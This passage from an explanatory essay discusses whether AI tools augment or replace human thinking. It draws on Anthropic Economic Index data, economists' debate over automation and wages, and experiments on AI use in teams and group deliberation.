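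A gentler approach is to place a short criticism beside each of the AI's suggestions. Ian Drosos and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 24 people who were using AI to draw up shortlists. The criticisms prompted critical thinking, but people's reactions to them depended on factors such as how urgent and important the task was. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask how such tools could justify the extra effort at work, where people mainly want to get things done. They also see a danger in the opposite design, which guides users so closely that they never get to know their material.

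OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks questions and gives hints, much as the guarded tutor did in the Turkish experiment. Unlike the students in that experiment, who could not turn the guardrails off, ChatGPT users can leave study mode whenever they want a quicker answer, so the design can only help those who want to think the problem through.

### What people do with Claude

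The largest public record of what people choose is the Anthropic Economic Index, for which Claude sorts samples of about a million conversations by how the user worked with it. In *Economic primitives*, its January report, Anthropic (2026) puts two patterns under automation and three under augmentation:

- Automation covers directive use, where the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, where the user automates a task but gives Claude feedback as needed.
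- Augmentation covers learning, where the user asks for information or explanations, task iteration, where the two work on something together, and validation, where the user asks for feedback on their own work.

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, augmentation made up 56% of conversations in January 2025, 47% in August and 52% in November. It was 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Automation overtook it in August, at 49%, before falling to 45%. These changes are too small to show much, especially since Anthropic changed the model that classifies the conversations between the August and November measurements.

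The difference is much larger between chat and the programming interface, through which companies' own software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic classed 77% of business use of that interface as automation in August 2025, and the share was still about three-quarters in November. In *Learning curves*, the March report, Anthropic (2026) describes a sharp drop by February. This probably reflects how the Index counts requests rather than businesses starting to collaborate with Claude. Much of the traffic by then came from Claude Code, Claude's coding agent, which splits one job into many small requests that the Index counts separately.

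The latest report, from June, gives no new overall shares but compares chat and Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, with Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026). A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of this gap arose because people doing the same kinds of work delegated more of it in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used a Sonnet model, so the product seems to matter more than the model. This is some evidence that product design affects how much people delegate, though people who want to delegate may also choose the product that makes it easy.

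Experience seems to lead people to collaborate with Claude more, although Anthropic had guessed that experienced users would automate more. People who had signed up at least six months earlier collaborated more and gave fewer directives than newer users. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjustments for the task, model, country and type of use. They may have learned from practice that collaborating with Claude is worthwhile. But people who had found it of little use had probably left by then, and early users may have been different from the start.

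The Index classifies what happens in a conversation, so it doesn't measure augmentation in Engelbart's sense, which concerns what a person becomes able to understand and solve. If the manager asks for a memo and sends it back five times for a different structure, the Index may count this as task iteration, a form of augmentation, even if she never follows the reasoning. If she writes the memo herself and has Claude convert three years of fuel receipts into a table, the Index counts this as directive use, a form of automation, although Licklider wanted to be rid of this sort of clerical work so he could think. The two categories can also be hard to tell apart. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop, which counts as automation.

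Counting conversations also doesn't measure how much work gets done in each one. Suppose that 53 of 100 conversations are augmentation, each producing half an hour's worth of work, and 45 are automation, each producing three hours' worth. Augmentation would then account for 53% of the conversations but only about 16% of the work.

For its June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and matched their answers to their conversations. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. Heavy delegators were more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments do not rule out a loss of skill.

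### Who gains from automation

People may also delegate because they are rewarded for it at work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers, companies and governments have too much reason to imitate workers and too little to extend what workers can do. A researcher who copies a human ability knows in advance that the task is possible. A manager who replaces a person with a machine on one task can easily compare the results, does not have to redesign the business, and saves on wages, usually the largest item in the budget. Governments in the United States also tax wages more heavily than equipment. The trap is that as machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose bargaining power and then have no way to insist on a better arrangement.

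Brynjolfsson thinks everyone else loses too, because most of the value created since ancient times has come from new things rather than cheaper versions of old ones. If Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to letting blood, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but still lived far worse than people do now. He also points out that Amazon changed how people find and buy books, rather than just putting robot cashiers in bookshops.

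In reply, *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that automating one person's skill can open a job to many others. London taxi drivers used to study the city's streets for three or four years to pass the licensing test. Now anyone with a phone can navigate using digital maps. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but many more people now work as drivers. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drive for Uber alone.

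Their model has two tasks, and output equals the smaller of the two, so neither navigating nor driving is useful without the other. Suppose 100 people can do both and earn $100 a day, while 200 can only drive and earn $40 a day elsewhere. If software does the navigating, each of the 300 can bring in $90 a day after paying for the software. If firms compete for drivers and pass all of this on to them, total earnings rise from $18,000 to $27,000 a day. The 200 newcomers each gain $50 a day, and the 100 skilled drivers each lose $10. Without the newcomers, the software could only lower the skilled drivers' pay, which is Brynjolfsson's trap. The wage assumption is optimistic, since a real company might keep much of the gain.

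Agrawal and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to sort technologies into automation and augmentation, because the same technology can do both to different people. It can also do both to one person. A new driver who navigates by phone earns more than before, so in the economists' sense the phone augments him. But he can work for years without learning the city, so the phone has replaced most of the thinking the old drivers did. Evidence that AI raises someone's pay or keeps them in work therefore does not show that it augments them in Engelbart's sense.

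Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but less hiring, and reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing people's roles. According to a Chinese-language summary, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), 55% of the uses with a clear benefit helped the company produce more, and 19% cut costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. This partly contradicts Brynjolfsson, since these companies used AI more to expand than to save money, but it supports his worry about who gets the gains. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so they may not be typical.

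The same interviews suggest why good methods spread slowly. One executive found that employees would not admit AI was saving them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

Anthropic's own staff face a different pressure, to read less of what their agents write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the hours its interactive agents worked outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. A company in this position can speed up its work by having people read less, and it would see the gain in speed long before it realized that nobody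 understood the results.

Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgment, while junior jobs make up a smaller share of technical hiring. Yet people usually acquire judgment in junior jobs. Huxiu describes one law firm's response. AI already drafts some documents there, and junior lawyers review the drafts with senior ones. The junior lawyers lose the practice of writing those drafts, but they hear an expert explain what is wrong with them, which many novices working alone never hear.

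Satya Nadella, who had called for AI to be scaffolding, offered a plan for whole companies in a June 2026 post. e-Literate's *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026) quotes it at length. Nadella thinks every company needs both human capital (including its people's knowledge, judgment and relationships) and "token capital" (the AI capability it builds and owns). In his plan, the AI learns from employees as they improve how they work, and makes their methods available throughout the firm. He expects both kinds of capital to grow. The post partly describes a market for Microsoft, which would profit from selling companies the means to do this.

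e-Literate objects that nothing in the plan makes employees more valuable. Once the AI has absorbed an idea, the company can pass it to cheaper workers who follow the AI's guidance. Brynjolfsson had already explained why this matters. Nobody can take knowledge out of a worker's head, which gives the worker some power, but a company can own knowledge in digital form. e-Literate proposes that the system record who contributed each idea, in a skills record that workers can take to their next job. (The writer's employer maintains standards for such records.) That might give people a reason to share their methods, though a record of past ideas does not ensure that anyone will go on having them.

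### Groups and private conversations

Nadella's plan resembles Engelbart's bootstrapping, but its results accumulate in a model, whereas Engelbart wanted them to accumulate in a record that people could read and work on together. In the 1962 fiction, Joe says that several people at separate consoles have worked on the same structures of argument, and that nothing they had tried before made a group so effective. By 1992 Engelbart was proposing a similar system for whole organizations, which would link records of members' discussions, information they had collected from outside, and a continually updated handbook of what they knew and planned. Someone who doubted a decision could follow the links back to the argument for it.

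Most people use language models alone. If five employees each ask a model about the delivery vans, the reasons for and against the courier stay in five private conversations, and colleagues see only the output. Huxiu describes "Claude grenades", long AI-written texts that enthusiasts send to their coworkers, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT department. The sender spends a few seconds on one, but the recipient may need more than ten minutes to understand it. Tankelevitch and colleagues also cite evidence that AI nudges groups of workers toward a smaller and less varied set of ideas, which would leave them with less to argue about.

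In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on teams. They asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, and gave some of them GPT-4. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the other groups' ideas were than those of people working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
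|---|---|---|
| One person | – | +0.37 |
| Pair | +0.24 | +0.39 |

In the experiment, AI raised the average quality of ideas more than a colleague did, and people who already had AI gained almost nothing on average from adding a colleague. However, pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas. A manager who looked only at the averages might decide to save the second salary. But the experiment lasted one day and scored only the ideas, so it could not show what specialists learn from each other over the years or what a company loses when they stop talking.

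Groups might also use AI more carefully than individuals. Johnson and Rick, in a paper for the Yokohama workshop, suggest that members can share the work of checking a model's contributions. But people in groups also leave work to one another, so each may assume someone else has checked. Mukhopadhyay and Luther found that an AI system for leaders of joint projects could help with particular tasks, such as making planning templates, but never became part of the whole workflow. The group's conversations were spread over several programs that the system could not access.

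In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that comes closer to Engelbart's aim. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the one with the widest predicted support. Members then write criticisms of the statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

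But the model composes the statement, and the group receives a paragraph without the links between its arguments. Someone who joined later could not tell which objection had changed which sentence, or what would have to be true for the group to change its mind. NLS could have stored those links in 1968 if people had been willing to type them in. A language model could now do much of the typing, and the members could spend their time checking whether the links were right.
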